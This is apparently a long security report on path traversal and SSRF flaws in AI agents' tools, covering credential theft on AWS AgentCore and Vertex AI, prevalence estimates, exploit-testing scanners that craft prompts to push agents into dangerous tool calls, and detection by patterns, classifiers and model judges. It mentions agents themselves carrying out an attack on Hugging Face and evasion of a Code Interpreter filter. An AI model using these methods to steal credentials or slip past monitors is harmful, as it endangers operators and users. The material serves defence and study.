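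AWS advises developers to upgrade to version 1.18.1 and never to pass untrusted or model-generated package names to the function. An application that must accept new names should check them against the strict naming rules of PyPI, the public collection of Python packages. A fixed list of approved packages is safer and suits most applications. A service that draws charts, for example, needs only a few libraries.

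An attacker who already has some access to the AWS account may not need to exploit a flaw. AgentCore has an operation that runs a shell command as the administrator inside an agent's microVM. It bypasses the model, so neither the model's refusals nor the application's checks apply. BeyondTrust showed that anyone with permission to use this operation could read the credentials of any agent runtime that accepts AWS identities for login, even one with far more privileges than their own. Runtimes that require a different kind of login reject the call. AWS's full-access policy for AgentCore includes this permission, so a company that gives the policy to all its developers may also be giving them the role of every agent whose runtime accepts AWS identities.

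BeyondTrust's simplest recommendation for interpreters and browsers is to omit the execution role unless the code has to use AWS services. Without a role, the metadata service has no credentials to return. An interpreter that only draws charts from data the application passes to it, for example, doesn't need a role. AgentCore Runtime always requires one, so its operators have to limit the role's permissions instead.

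### What a stolen role can do

Stolen credentials give an attacker only the permissions of the agent's role. For example, two customer-service agents might do the same job and have the same flaw in their URL tool. If the first agent's role can only call one model and read one folder of product manuals, someone who steals its credentials can read the manuals and run up the company's bill for the model. If the second agent's role can read every folder in the account, the same flaw exposes every file in the account.

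AgentCore's default roles were closer to the second example. AWS offered a starter toolkit that set up an agent, its storage and its role with a single command. Unit 42 examined this role in a second report in April 2026. The role's permissions applied across the AWS account, although they could have been limited to the new agent's own resources.

| What the default role allowed | What an attacker could do with it |
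|---|---|
| Read and write any agent's memory | Read another agent's conversations with its users, or plant false information in them |
| Download any container image in the account | Read the source code of other agents and unrelated programs |
| Use any code interpreter | Run code with that interpreter's role, which might have more permissions |
| Call any agent runtime | Make a more privileged agent do something |

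To read another agent's memory, an attacker needed the memory's identifier, which ends in random characters. Unit 42 used the second permission to download the target agent's container image and found the identifier in a settings file. The identifier was not a strong barrier anyway, since identifiers usually appear in logs and configuration files and their owners have no particular reason to protect them.

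An attacker still had to compromise one agent first, but the default role determined what they could access afterwards, so a weak test agent could expose a carefully protected one in the same account. Zenity Labs similarly found that the credentials its researchers stole let them discover and call other agents in the region, and read, delete or alter private conversations.

AWS's security team told Unit 42 that roles created this way "should never be used in a production system." AWS also added a warning to its documentation that the toolkit's default roles were for development and testing. The warning was accurate, but it only helps developers who read it, and developers choose a starter toolkit partly to avoid writing a role themselves. Test agents also tend to go into production without being rebuilt. In June 2026, two months after Unit 42's report, *AgentCore or AgentSore* (Torkura, 2026)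 still described the toolkit as shipping an overly permissive role and demonstrated attacks that used it. SC Media reports that the excessive permissions remained until at least September, when AWS addressed them.

AWS has since made narrower roles easier to write. According to its *Release notes for Amazon Bedrock AgentCore*, operators on the newer version of AgentCore Runtime have been able since October to limit each session to its own data while all sessions share one role. Before that, separating customers' data through roles would have required a role for each session. Operators still have to write the policy that applies the limits.

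Unit 42 found a similar problem in Google's Vertex AI, which also hosts agents. By default, an agent there ran as a service agent, a kind of service account that Google creates and manages in the customer's project. The researchers deployed an agent with a tool that requested this account's credentials from the metadata service. Google requires a header on such requests, but the tool's code could add it. The credentials let the researchers list and read all the files that the project kept in Google's cloud storage, whether or not the agent needed them. The credentials also gave access to some of Google's own private container images.

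The researchers wrote the agent themselves, so their test shows what a malicious or compromised agent could do, which is a risk a company takes when it deploys an agent written by someone else. It does not show that an outsider could take over any agent on Vertex AI. Google responded by documenting more clearly which accounts and resources Vertex AI uses. It recommends that customers supply their own service account with only the permissions the agent needs. Like AWS's advice on custom roles, this leaves the customer to work out what those permissions are.

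## How common are these flaws, and have attackers used them?

Published estimates of how many MCP servers have such flaws range from less than 1% to 82%, mostly because the researchers counted different things. Some counted servers that use a potentially dangerous operation, such as opening a file. Others counted servers where a scanner flagged a possible flaw, and a few counted only flaws they had exploited in a test.

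Suppose 100 servers each have a tool that uses a risky operation to open files. A scanner finds no path check in the code of 30 of them, but 20 of those check the path in a library that the scanner didn't read, and seven accept only names from a fixed list. A tester opens a forbidden file on the remaining three. Someone could accurately report 100%, 30% or 3%, depending on whether they counted the servers that use the risky operation, those the scanner flagged, or those where the tester opened a forbidden file.

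### Servers that use risky operations

The security company Endor Labs found that 82% of 2,614 MCP implementations "use file system operations prone to Path Traversal" (Kennedy, 2026, *Classic Vulnerabilities Meet AI Infrastructure*). It also found that 67% use functions related to code injection and 34% use functions related to command injection, in which an outsider's text becomes part of a command that the machine runs. Kennedy gives no figure for SSRF.

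The company's summary of the underlying research is more cautious. Plate and Compagna (2025), in *State of Dependency Management 2025*, write that 82% of MCP servers use sensitive functions "that require careful security controls to avoid vulnerabilities." Neither wording means that 82% of servers are vulnerable. A server that reads meeting notes has to open files, so it can count towards the 82% even if it checks every path correctly. The figure is still useful for estimating how many servers need a path check, but not how many lack one.

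People often overstate such figures when they repeat them. The security company CloudSEK repeats the 82% accurately, but describes the 34% of servers that use functions related to command injection as "susceptible to command injection."

### Servers with suspected flaws

The best-known SSRF estimate comes from BlueRock, the company that objected to MarkItDown's unrestricted tool. *OLD BUG, NEW DELIVERY* (2026), a post on a security blog, reports that BlueRock scanned more than 7,000 publicly exposed MCP servers and found 36.7% of them, or about 2,600, potentially vulnerable. According to Petri, these servers shared "unbounded network fetch behavior", meaning that they would fetch any address a caller supplied.

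This is stronger evidence than the use of a fetch function alone, but an attacker still needs a useful target that the server can reach. A firewall may block the server's connections to internal addresses, or the server may run on a machine with no metadata service and no internal network. The word "potentially" is therefore important, but the blog post's title omits it, as does Bishop Fox's heading, "Systemic SSRF Across 2,500 MCP Servers."

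Estimates of suspected path traversal also vary widely. Enkrypt AI, which sells security products for AI systems, reports it in 19% of the 1,000 servers it scanned. Securin, another security company, reports it in 1,219 servers, "nearly half" of those it scanned. The companies may have scanned different kinds of servers, and scanners differ in what they count as a path check. A scanner that recognises only a few standard library functions will flag many servers whose developers wrote their own sound checks.

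Li and Gao (2025), in *A First Look at the Security Issues in the Model Context Protocol*, collected 67,057 servers from six public registries, where users find servers to install. Their analysis tool, MCPInspect, found exploitable vulnerabilities in 833 servers. The vulnerable share is higher than the 1.2% these numbers imply, because this part of the analysis covered only the four registries that link to code hosted elsewhere and left out npm and Smithery. The 833 also include servers with other kinds of flaw, such as code injection, so the figure is not an estimate for path traversal or SSRF alone.

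The internet infrastructure company Akamai examined about 300 official MCP servers and reported vulnerabilities in three projects. The vulnerabilities involved SQL injection, missing authentication and exposed data, and none involved path traversal or SSRF. Official servers may get more careful review than hobby projects, so this low rate may not apply to public servers in general.

### From 17,558 suspected flaws to 93 real ones

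*Hunt Them All*, by Oliveira and Fiser of the security company Trend Micro, describes a search of 19,077 public repositories (project folders on the code-sharing site GitHub) that contained MCP servers. The researchers started with suspected flaws and then checked a sample by hand.

| Step | Flaws remaining |
|---|---|
| An agent built on Google's Gemini looked for every possible flaw | 17,558 |
| A second agent, using the same model, removed obvious mistakes | Just over 15,000 |
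| The researchers drew a random sample | 2,287 |
| An agent built on Claude Haiku 4.5 checked the sample against the code | 438 |
| The researchers reviewed the remaining flaws by hand | 93 |

Even after three rounds of automated review, only about one in five suspected flaws was real. More than half of the 438 were "context-irrelevant", meaning the agent had ignored what the rest of the program did. For example, it might report that a caller could use SQL injection to change a database when the server already let callers change it. The researchers had also told the agent not to report missing logins, because most MCP servers lack them, but it ignored this instruction in 17% of instances.

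Path traversal accounted for 19% of the 93 confirmed flaws, or about 18, making it less common than SQL injection and remote code execution. This figure is not comparable with Enkrypt AI's 19%, which is a share of servers rather than flaws.

Oliveira and Fiser estimated the total by dividing 93 by 2,287 to get 4.1%, then multiplying this by 19,000 repositories to get about 770. But the 4.1% is the share of suspected flaws that were real, not the share of repositories that had one. It should be multiplied by the just over 15,000 suspected flaws that the researchers sampled from, which gives about 610 real flaws.

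The number of vulnerable repositories is lower still, because some have more than one flaw. The 93 confirmed flaws apparently came from 68 repositories, an average of 1.4 each. The true average is probably higher, because the sample had only about 15% of the suspected flaws and would often have included just one of several in the same repository. Dividing 610 by 1.4 therefore gives a rough upper limit of 450 repositories, or 2.3% of the total. The same calculation for path traversal gives about 120 flaws, in at most 0.6% of repositories.

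These corrected figures assume that the automated review discarded no real flaws. Oliveira and Fiser allow that the Claude agent may have kept only 60% of the real flaws in the sample, which would raise the total from 610 to about 1,000. They could have measured this percentage by checking some of the 1,849 suspected flaws that the agent discarded. Any real flaws that the first agent missed would raise the total further.

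Oliveira and Fiser also suggest that AI-written code is more likely to be vulnerable. They found signs of AI-written code in 42.6% of the repositories with confirmed flaws, compared with their conservative estimate of at least 20% overall. The difference may be real, but the overall share depends heavily on which signs count. About 8% of repositories had a file with more than ten error-handling blocks, about 19% had one with more than five, and half had unused imports. Larger projects are also more likely to contain both a flaw and one of these signs because they have more code.

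### How taint analysis finds a flaw

Taint analysis traces whether untrusted input can reach a dangerous operation in a program's code. It relies on lists of sources, where untrusted input enters the program; sinks, which are the dangerous operations; and sanitizers, which are the checks or changes that make the input safe. In an MCP server, the tools' parameters are sources because a model fills them in and an outsider may have influenced the model. Functions that open files or fetch URLs are sinks.

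Suppose a tool has a parameter called "title". The code adds ".txt" to the title, joins the result to the name of the notes folder and opens the file at that path. The analysis proceeds as follows:

1. It marks "title" as tainted.
2. It marks the file name as tainted, because the code built it from the title.
3. It marks the joined path as tainted for the same reason.
4. It finds that the tainted path reaches a function that opens files, with no sanitizer in between, and reports an alert.

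If the developer had used safe_join to build the path, the analysis could treat the result as clean and report nothing.

The results depend on how complete and accurate the lists are. If a function that opens files is missing from the list of sinks, the analysis misses any flaw that involves it. If the analysis doesn't recognise a developer's own path check, it may report a flaw that doesn't exist. It can also miss a real flaw by treating a faulty check as sound. For example, an analysis that accepted any comparison with the permitted folder's name would have missed the prefix error in the reference filesystem server.

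VIPER-MCP, the testing system that found the flaw in lanhu-mcp, reduces these errors by trying to exploit each suspected flaw. Its first phase is a taint analysis of servers written in Python, JavaScript or TypeScript. Sun and colleagues gave it lists of sinks, including 133 Python functions that handle files and 84 that make web requests. A basic alert gives only the location of the suspect code, so a second pass works out which of the server's tools leads to that code.

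The second phase runs the server with an agent connected to it. A language model writes four prompts, each meant to make the agent call the vulnerable tool with a dangerous argument. Extra code in the server records every call to a sink and the value that reached it. VIPER-MCP scores each attempt on whether the agent chose the right tool and on how far the value got, then revises the best prompt and tries again. In the large scan, a flaw counted as confirmed only if the attempt had a visible effect, such as returning the contents of a forbidden file.

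Both phases of the system contribute a lot. The full system triggered flaws in 120 of 130 vulnerable test servers. That fell to 85 without the pass that matches code to tools, and to 77 when the system chose at random which prompt to revise instead of choosing by score.

### What VIPER-MCP found

Sun and colleagues scanned 39,884 repositories and confirmed 106 previously unknown vulnerabilities, an average of about one per 376 repositories. By the time they wrote the paper, 67 had CVE numbers, the standard identifiers for publicly disclosed flaws.

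| Type of flaw | Entries | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Command injection | 34 | 52% |
| Path traversal | 23 | 35% |
| SSRF | 8 | 12% |
| SSRF and path traversal | 1 | 2% |

If the other confirmed flaws have a similar mix of types, VIPER-MCP found about 40 path traversal flaws, or roughly one per 1,000 repositories. That rate is about a sixth of the upper limit for path traversal from Trend Micro's data.

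VIPER-MCP's rate is probably too low, for three reasons. The scan excluded flaws that someone had already disclosed. VIPER-MCP also has to start a server before it can attack it, and some servers need an outside service or database that isn't available during automated testing. Finally, the scan counted a flaw only if an agent passed on the dangerous argument intact, but an attacker who can connect to a server directly doesn't need an agent.

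SSRF may be rare in this list partly because the researchers excluded tools whose dangerous behavior was intended, such as those designed to run any command the user gives. A general web-fetching tool is harder to classify, as the dispute over MarkItDown shows.

The rates also weight every repository equally, so an abandoned weekend project counts as much as mcp-atlassian, which has millions of downloads. Even a 1% rate could put many people at risk if the vulnerable servers included popular ones. Large organisations make these mistakes too. In *Google, JPMorgan and two governments fixed the same MCP flaw*, Stanciuc (2026) cites the researcher Syed Anas Mohiuddin as saying that Google, the bank JPMorgan, the database company Weaviate, the French government's digital agency and an Indonesian city all fixed the same SSRF flaw in their MCP servers.

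### How often scanners are wrong

Sun and colleagues compared VIPER-MCP with two other scanners on 130 vulnerable servers and 130 harmless ones. MCPSafetyScanner uses several language model agents to probe a running server. Cisco's MCP Scanner checks the server's configuration and uses a model to assess its tool descriptions.

| Scanner | Vulnerable servers missed | Harmless servers flagged |
|---|---|---|
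| VIPER-MCP | 10 of 130 (7.7%) | 0 of 130 |
| MCPSafetyScanner | 83 of 130 (63.8%) | 56 of 130 (43.1%) |
| Cisco's MCP Scanner | 95 of 130 (73.1%) | 32 of 130 (24.6%) |

In this test, a warning from either of the other two scanners was almost no help in identifying servers with these flaws. Cisco's scanner flagged 27% of the vulnerable servers and 25% of the harmless ones. MCPSafetyScanner flagged 36% of the vulnerable servers and 43% of the harmless ones, so a server it flagged was slightly less likely to be vulnerable than one it passed.

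Both scanners tended to treat powerful tools as dangerous. A tool that reads files looks risky from its description, whether or not the code checks the path. Shi and colleagues found that most descriptions don't mention security restrictions, so a scanner that reads only descriptions usually can't tell whether a tool has them. These false positives are also a reason to distrust prevalence figures that come from a scanner alone. A scanner that flags a quarter of harmless servers will report a rate of about 25% even if no server is vulnerable.

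The comparison favoured VIPER-MCP in some ways. Cisco's scanner also looks for problems such as suspicious tool descriptions, but the test did not count those findings. Sun and colleagues also had to change MCPSafetyScanner to give a yes-or-no verdict, which its designers had not intended.

A bigger problem is that VIPER-MCP itself had discovered the flaws in 67 of the 130 vulnerable servers, so it was likely to find them again. The other 63 servers, whose flaws other people had disclosed, are a fairer test. If all ten misses were among those 63, its miss rate there was 15.9%, about twice the published rate.

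The ten misses all seem to be servers whose flaws VIPER-MCP hadn't discovered itself. Sun and colleagues say it missed them because their flaws were of types it doesn't look for, such as SQL injection, and all 67 of its own discoveries were of the three types it does look for. This explanation also implies that VIPER-MCP found every server in the test with path traversal, SSRF or command injection. It is therefore better at finding these flaws than the 15.9% miss rate suggests, but worse at finding MCP flaws in general than the 7.7% miss rate suggests.

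VIPER-MCP's miss rate was probably higher in the large scan, because some servers may not have started properly. Sun and colleagues had already got all 63 of the other servers to run. The absence of false alarms is more convincing, because VIPER-MCP reports a flaw only after exploiting it. But with only 130 harmless servers in the test, the true false-alarm rate could be as high as about 2%.

### Agents that change suspicious arguments

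VIPER-MCP often needed several attempts because the agent changed the argument before passing it to the tool, as it did with lanhu-mcp. Sun and colleagues saw something similar in a server called context-sync. Its tool for Git, the version control program, was open to command injection because it put a file path into a command without making it safe. At first the agent supplied a normal path, and later it altered the special characters that would have changed the command. VIPER-MCP needed eight rounds to get a dangerous value through and produce a visible effect.

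The researchers describe this as a general tendency of agents to make arguments fit the expected format. The agent may not recognise an attack, and may instead correct a strange file path as if it were a typing error. An attacker who plants text on a web page and never sees the results has a harder task than one who can see them and keep adjusting the prompt.

The choice of agent model made little difference to whether the agent eventually passed on a dangerous value. A separate experiment used five models, both as the agent and as the model that wrote and revised the prompts. When GPT-5.4-mini wrote the prompts, VIPER-MCP triggered flaws in 83 to 88 of the 130 servers, whichever model was the agent. When Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote them, the total never exceeded two, because it usually refused to write attacks. Yet when Claude Haiku 4.5 was the agent and GPT-5.4-mini wrote the prompts, the attacks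 succeeded on 83 servers.

### Demonstrations and attacks

Most known incidents are demonstrations, in which researchers exploit a flaw to prove it exists and then report it, rather than attacks, in which someone exploits a flaw to harm a victim. Demonstrations can still involve live products. Tenable's *SSRFing the Web with the Help of Copilot Studio* describes an SSRF flaw in Microsoft's service for building agents. The researchers used the service's ability to make web requests to reach information about its internal workings, with a possible effect on other customers. This is good evidence that such a flaw can exist in a major commercial product, but not that a criminal had found it.

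Severity scores measure how easy a flaw is to exploit and how much harm could follow, so they don't show whether attackers have used it either. OffSeq's *CVE-2026-141591* (2026) describes an SSRF flaw in the functions that check URLs and their IP addresses in mcp-fetch-server, a tool that retrieves web pages for agents. The flaw has a critical score of 9.2 out of 10, but OffSeq, which tracks security threats, lists it as not known to be exploited. The entry dates from December 2, 2026, so attackers have had little time to use the flaw since its disclosure.

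The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) keeps a catalogue of flaws that attackers are known to have exploited. Pentest-Tools.com's *mcp-atlassian < 0.17.0* marks the SSRF flaw in the mcp-atlassian server as absent from the catalogue. The server would have been an obvious target, because it is popular and researchers published a complete attack on it. Still, the flaw's absence is only weak evidence that nobody exploited it, because CISA can list a flaw only if someone has noticed and reported an attack.

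In August 2026, attackers exploited CVE-2026-64849, a flaw in MLflow, an open-source platform for tracking machine-learning experiments and managing models. MLflow is infrastructure, not a tool that an agent calls to read a file or fetch a page. The exploitation shows that attackers are interested in AI systems, but it did not involve steering an agent into a forbidden request.

Chainlit, the chatbot framework with the SSRF flaw mentioned earlier, also had a flaw that let a logged-in user read files on the server, according to The Hacker News. Researchers found and reported both flaws, which were in the web application's own code. An attacker could therefore exploit them with ordinary web requests, without getting a model to call a tool. This makes them examples of flaws in software for building chatbots rather than attacks through an agent.

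Real attacks involving agents have also taken other forms. CloudSEK names postmark-mcp as the first confirmed malicious MCP server in the wild. Its users had installed a program with a backdoor, and perfect path checks in their other tools would not have protected them. The OpenAI agents carried out the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face themselves, without being tricked into it by an outsider.

None of these cases is a confirmed attack in which an outsider used path traversal or SSRF in an agent's tool to harm a victim. Such attacks may be rare because criminals have easier ways to steal credentials, such as phishing or searching public code for keys published by mistake. They may also go unrecognised. If an agent fetched a cloud machine's credentials and someone used them a day later, the victim might discover the theft but have no record of the tool call that exposed the credentials.

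## What can be detected in the text of prompts and tool calls?

Before an agent opens a forbidden file or address, the path or URL usually appears in text, such as the user's prompt or the arguments of a tool call. The most common way to detect such requests is to search this text for known signs. An operator can also have a trained model judge from the text whether the request looks harmful.

### Signs that few ordinary tasks need

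A pattern rule raises an alert when a piece of text contains a particular string or fits a particular format. These are the usual signs of path traversal and SSRF:

| Sign | What it may mean | A harmless reason for it |
|---|---|---|
| Parent-directory sequences (`../`) | The path leaves the permitted folder | A web page's code refers to an image in a neighbouring folder |
| Names of sensitive files, such as the system's password file or SSH keys | Someone wants passwords or keys | A developer asks for help with a login problem |
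| Schemes other than http and https | A URL tool is about to open a local file | A user wants to convert a document on their own disk |
| Internal addresses | The request goes to a private service | A developer is testing a website on their own machine |
| The metadata service's address or paths | Someone wants a cloud machine's credentials | An engineer asks how the service works |

These signs are useful because few ordinary tasks involve them. Someone who wants a summary of meeting notes has no reason to name the system's password file. The metadata address is an especially clear sign because legitimate requests to it normally come from AWS's libraries, so it rarely appears in a prompt or a tool call.

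The reliability of the other signs depends more on the agent's job. A coding agent constantly uses `..` in file paths and refers to localhost, so a rule that almost never raises a false alarm on a travel assistant could raise hundreds a day on a coding agent.

Xing, Qi and colleagues (2025), in *MCP-Guard*, tested a rule that looks for sensitive paths such as .ssh and .env, a common name for settings files that hold passwords. The rule made no errors on the benchmark and took about 0.05 milliseconds per sample. But GPT-4 wrote the benchmark's data-theft attacks, which focused on well-known files. The harmless samples were tool descriptions rather than live calls, so the test didn't include cases such as a developer editing a .env file for a good reason.

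### Elastic's rule for AgentCore

Elastic, which sells search and security monitoring software, published a pattern rule for Amazon Bedrock AgentCore in July 2026. Elastic's *AWS Bedrock AgentCore Runtime Prompt Targeting Credentials or Instance Metadata* (2026) includes the full query, which works as follows:

1. It reads the application logs of AgentCore Runtime, which record the prompt that the caller sent.
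2. It converts each prompt to lower case, so that capital letters make no difference.
3. It keeps only the records of calls that invoke an agent.
4. It compares each prompt with three groups of patterns and selects the record if any group matches.
5. It returns the record's details, including the agent and the session, for an analyst to review.

| Group | What the prompt must contain | A harmless prompt that would match |
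|---|---|---|
| Metadata | The metadata service's address, a similar address that AWS containers use, or part of a path to metadata, session tokens or credentials | A question about what 169.254.169.254 is for |
| AWS keys | The name of either part of an AWS key pair | A question about how to replace a lost secret access key |
| Overrides | A phrase often used to override an agent's instructions, together with a word such as "reveal", "password" or "token" | A question about a phone's developer mode that mentions a password |

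Elastic says false positives may come from security testers who send such prompts deliberately and from developers who legitimately discuss the metadata service or the format of AWS keys. Elastic recommends confirming who sent the prompt and excluding approved testers. These steps would not help a company whose agent answers customers' questions about AWS, because the second group of patterns would match many ordinary questions. The company would probably have to turn that group off.

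The rule runs every ten minutes and searches the last thirty minutes of logs, so a later run can still find an entry that arrives late. It can't block anything, because the agent may have finished its work before the next run. An alert is still useful, because stolen credentials usually work for hours and the operator can cut off the role's access.

The main limitation is that the rule is applied only to the caller's prompt, so it can't detect instructions in web pages the agent fetches. In the planted-review attack on TicketOracle, for example, the user's question would match none of the patterns. The rule could also miss a direct request that gives the metadata address in an unfamiliar notation.

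### Prompts, arguments and outputs

| Text to check | What it can show | What it can miss | When the check can run |
|---|---|---|---|
| The prompt | What the caller asked for | Instructions from web pages, documents and other tools | Before the model runs |
| The tool call's arguments | The path or URL that the tool is about to use | Redirects, changed host names, and requests made by code that the agent runs | Before the tool runs |
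| The tool's output | What the file or service returned | Blind requests, whose response never reaches the agent | After the request, but before the model or the user receives the result |

Tool call arguments are usually the best place to look for path traversal and server-side request forgery (SSRF). A hostile user, a planted web page and a model's own mistake all lead to the same kind of tool call, so one check on the arguments can cover all three. The check can also run early enough to block the request.

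Some requests don't pass through such a check. In the Pydantic AI flaw, the library downloaded an attachment without any tool call. *guardscope* (Toyoda, Leung and U, 2026) lists 15 routes by which an agent's decision can take effect. A gateway, a program between the harness and its remote tools, checks only the calls that go through it, so it can miss calls to a local filesystem server. A check inside the harness covers those calls but can miss what a background process does after its tool call has ended. Five of the routes bypass every design in the paper except monitoring in the operating system's kernel. The experiments covered only four of the 15 routes, and the other results come from analysing the designs.

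Checking a tool's output can reveal a leak, but it can't prevent the request. Elastic's *AWS Bedrock Model Prompt or Completion Containing Credentials* describes a rule that searches the input and output of Amazon Bedrock models for live credentials, such as AWS key identifiers and private keys. Because the model's input includes tool results, the rule can find a key that a tool has just fetched, if the agent uses a Bedrock model and the operator logs its requests. AWS key identifiers are easy to match because they have a fixed prefix and length, but a password on an internal wiki page may be harder to match because it could look like any other word.

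### Resolve the argument before matching it

A detection rule, like the tool itself, should check the canonical path or address. Otherwise it will miss any spelling its author did not list.

Canonicalization also reduces false alarms. Suppose an agent is working in /home/agent/project/docs and requests ../images/logo.png. A rule that searches the raw text for two dots raises an alert, but a rule that checks the resolved path does not, because the path resolves to /home/agent/project/images/logo.png, which is inside the project.

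*ClawGuard* (2026), a security framework for agents, applies its rules to the resolved file path and the target domain. If a call contains several paths or domains, the strictest result applies. The framework sends calls that look deliberately obscured to a person for review, because a user who wants a file normally names it. *Evaluating a Layered Prompt-Injection Defence for the Model Context Protocol* (Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş, 2026) describes a rule engine that decodes several common encodings and then checks four versions of each text, including the original, against 93 patterns. Checking the original is sensible because an unusual encoding can itself be a sign of an attack.

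Canonicalization works for paths and addresses but not for programs, which have no single standard form. Elastic's *AWS Bedrock AgentCore Execution Role Used Outside Its Runtime* reports that researchers evaded a string filter on AgentCore's Code Interpreter and could then copy credentials out.

### Classifiers and model judges

Some of an agent's requests are suspicious only because they don't fit what the user asked for. An agent helping someone find a recipe has no reason to open salaries.xlsx, but a pattern rule is unlikely to list that file. For security audits, *Securing the AI Agent* (Yang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) recommends fixed rules for known problems with clear signs, and analysis by a language model for problems that depend on meaning. The same division works for live calls.

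Two common alternatives to patterns are classifiers and model judges. A classifier is a model, often small, trained to sort text into categories such as "harmless" and "attack". A model judge is a general language model prompted to judge whether a piece of text or a tool call is acceptable. Xing and colleagues tested all three methods on 2,153 attacks and 3,105 harmless tool descriptions, holding back a fifth of the samples for evaluation. The false-alarm rates below are calculated from their published precision (the share of alerts that were real attacks) and this mix of samples.

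| Method | Attacks caught | Harmless samples flagged | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patterns | 38.9% | 0.6% | 2 milliseconds |
| Trained classifier | 93.5% | 2.2% | 55 milliseconds |
| GPT-4o-mini as a judge | 97.0% | 5.8% | 788 milliseconds |
| All three in sequence | 99.5% | 6.4% | 506 milliseconds |

The patterns detected 38.9% of attacks and rarely flagged anything harmless. That figure covers many kinds of attack, including some with no fixed wording, so it is not the detection rate for path traversal or SSRF. The classifier had trained on attacks from the same benchmark, which probably improved its score.

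A classifier can do much worse on text that differs from its training data. In *Passing the Test You Trained On*, Liu (2026) tested fifteen classifiers that look for prompt injection in tool outputs. One of them, PIGuard, caught 95.1% of the injections in a benchmark that resembled its training data, but only 2.1% in AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated agent tasks. In both tests, Liu set the threshold to flag 1% of harmless text.

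At its default threshold, PIGuard flagged 29.5% of AgentDojo's harmless tool outputs, including a message that confirmed a new password. Because one task can involve several outputs, this would have blocked 59.8% of the tasks. The best classifier, from Horizon-Labs, flagged none of those outputs and caught 82.2% of the injections at the 1% setting. The attacks were fixed in advance, so an attacker who adapted to the classifier could probably get more injections past it. These classifiers look for planted instructions, not forbidden paths or addresses, so they would not flag an internal page that contained only a list of customers.

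Anthropic has published error rates for a judge that checks live tool calls. Its coding agent, Claude Code, has an "auto mode" in which a model decides whether an action can go ahead without the user's approval. A quick first check errs on the side of blocking, and a second check reasons about whatever the first one flagged. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives these results:

| Test | First check alone | Both checks |
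|---|---|---|
| False alarms on 10,000 real tool calls | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| Misses on 52 real actions that went beyond what the user wanted | 6.6% | 17% |
| Misses on 1,000 artificial attempts to send data out | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The last test is the most relevant to URL tools because it included attempts to hide credentials in a URL. The judge receives only the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Anthropic removes tool outputs so that text planted in a web page can't influence the judge directly. Without those outputs, the judge can't determine whether the agent found a value in a document or made it up.

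An independent test had much worse results than Anthropic's. *Measuring the Permission Gate* used deliberately ambiguous tasks, where the user's aim was clear but the permitted scope was not. Auto mode missed 81.0% of the actions it should have blocked and stopped 19.8% of those it should have allowed, according to BestHub's *Can Claude Code’s Auto Mode Replace Human Review*. Many of the misses were file edits that never reached the judge, because auto mode automatically allows edits inside the project. The judge still missed 70.3% of the actions that did reach it and should have been blocked. The tasks were harder than ordinary work, so these rates don't contradict Anthropic's, but they show how much a judge's error rate depends on the test.

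Auto mode also lets file reads skip the judge because they don't change anything. *Least-Privilege Auditing of Agent Tool Calls with Intent Graphs and Reasoning-Guided Escalation* (2026) describes a similar exemption for tools that read the user's own data, though the tool that fetches web pages is still audited because a URL can carry data out. The reasoning is that an unwanted read does no harm unless the agent then writes or sends something. That makes sense for an agent on the user's own laptop, but not for a hosted assistant with a hostile user, who can receive the contents of a forbidden file in the agent's ordinary answer.

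None of these error rates is specific to path traversal or metadata requests. The closest figure for file paths comes from *Don't Let the Claw Grip Your Hand* (Shan, Xin and colleagues, 2026), which tested the agent OpenClaw with six models. Without added protection, the agent resisted an average of 17% of attempts to leave its workspace. The researchers then added a layer with 35 patterns, a model judge and human approval for risky actions. Across all types of attack, resistance rose from 17–83%, depending on the model, to 19–92%, with little gain for the weakest model.

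An operator can use patterns for clear cases and a model for the rest. *ClawSentry* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) checks every action with fixed rules and sends only uncertain ones to a model, which kept model reviews to 13.8% of the volume that the rules handled. In one test, the full system cut the success rate of hidden malicious instructions from 39.55% to 2.61%, while the share of tasks completed fell by less than one percentage point. The system also records what it has blocked, so it can detect an agent trying to reach the same file with a different tool.

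### Why most alerts can be false

Even an accurate detector produces mostly false alerts when attacks are rare. In a hypothetical example, agents make one million tool calls, ten of them malicious. A detector that catches 99% of malicious calls and wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless ones would raise about ten true alerts and 1,000 false ones, so only about 1% of its alerts would be real.

*PreAct-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for systems that monitor agents, gives the general formula:

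precision = (p × d) / (p × d + (1 − p) × f)

Here p is the share of calls that are malicious, d is the detection rate and f is the false-alarm rate. In the example, p is 0.00001, d is 0.99 and f is 0.001, which gives a precision of 0.0098. Changing only the false-alarm rate has a large effect:

| False-alarm rate | False alerts | True alerts | Share of alerts that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10,000 | 10 | 0.1% |
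| 0.1% | 1,000 | 10 | 1% |
| 0.001% | 10 | 10 | 50% |

Raising the detection rate from 99% to 100% would add only a tenth of a true alert on average, so it is usually better to reduce false alarms first. For example, a detector can match the resolved address instead of searching the whole prompt for the word "token".

If an analyst spends five minutes on each alert, 1,000 false alerts take about 83 hours. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026), which studies agents' failures rather than attacks, recommends choosing the alert threshold based on how many alerts staff can handle. This may mean the detector misses more attacks, but a team that gets more alerts than it can read will also miss attacks.

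### When to block, ask or only record

Blocking makes sense when a request is almost never legitimate and wrongly blocking it does little harm. A recipe assistant's URL tool doesn't need to contact the metadata service, so the harness can block every such call. According to Anthropic, Claude Code applies its fixed deny rules before the model judge, so the judge can't override them.

How much a wrongly blocked call disrupts a task depends on what happens next. At the 0.4% false-alarm rate that Anthropic measured, a million harmless calls would lead to 4,000 wrong refusals. In auto mode, the agent gets the reason for the refusal and usually finds another way to do the task. After three refusals in a row or twenty in a session, the agent goes back to asking the user. If every refusal ended the session instead, the same error rate would make long tasks very frustrating.

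Asking a person is better when the answer depends on something only that person knows, such as whether the agent may read a neighbouring project. But people are poor at reviewing frequent requests. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of permission prompts. In a study with 1,053 paid testers, the company replaced one prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused it 13.6% of the time, while auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands. Testers who had already answered 50 or more prompts refused it about 5% of the time. The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they may have been less careful than usual, but the decline during a session suggests that an agent should ask rarely.

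Referring calls to a person can also make a detector look more accurate than it is. In one configuration, the system that Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş examined blocked only 1.51% of harmless requests, but it blocked or referred 11.70%, so about one harmless request in ten needed a person's decision.

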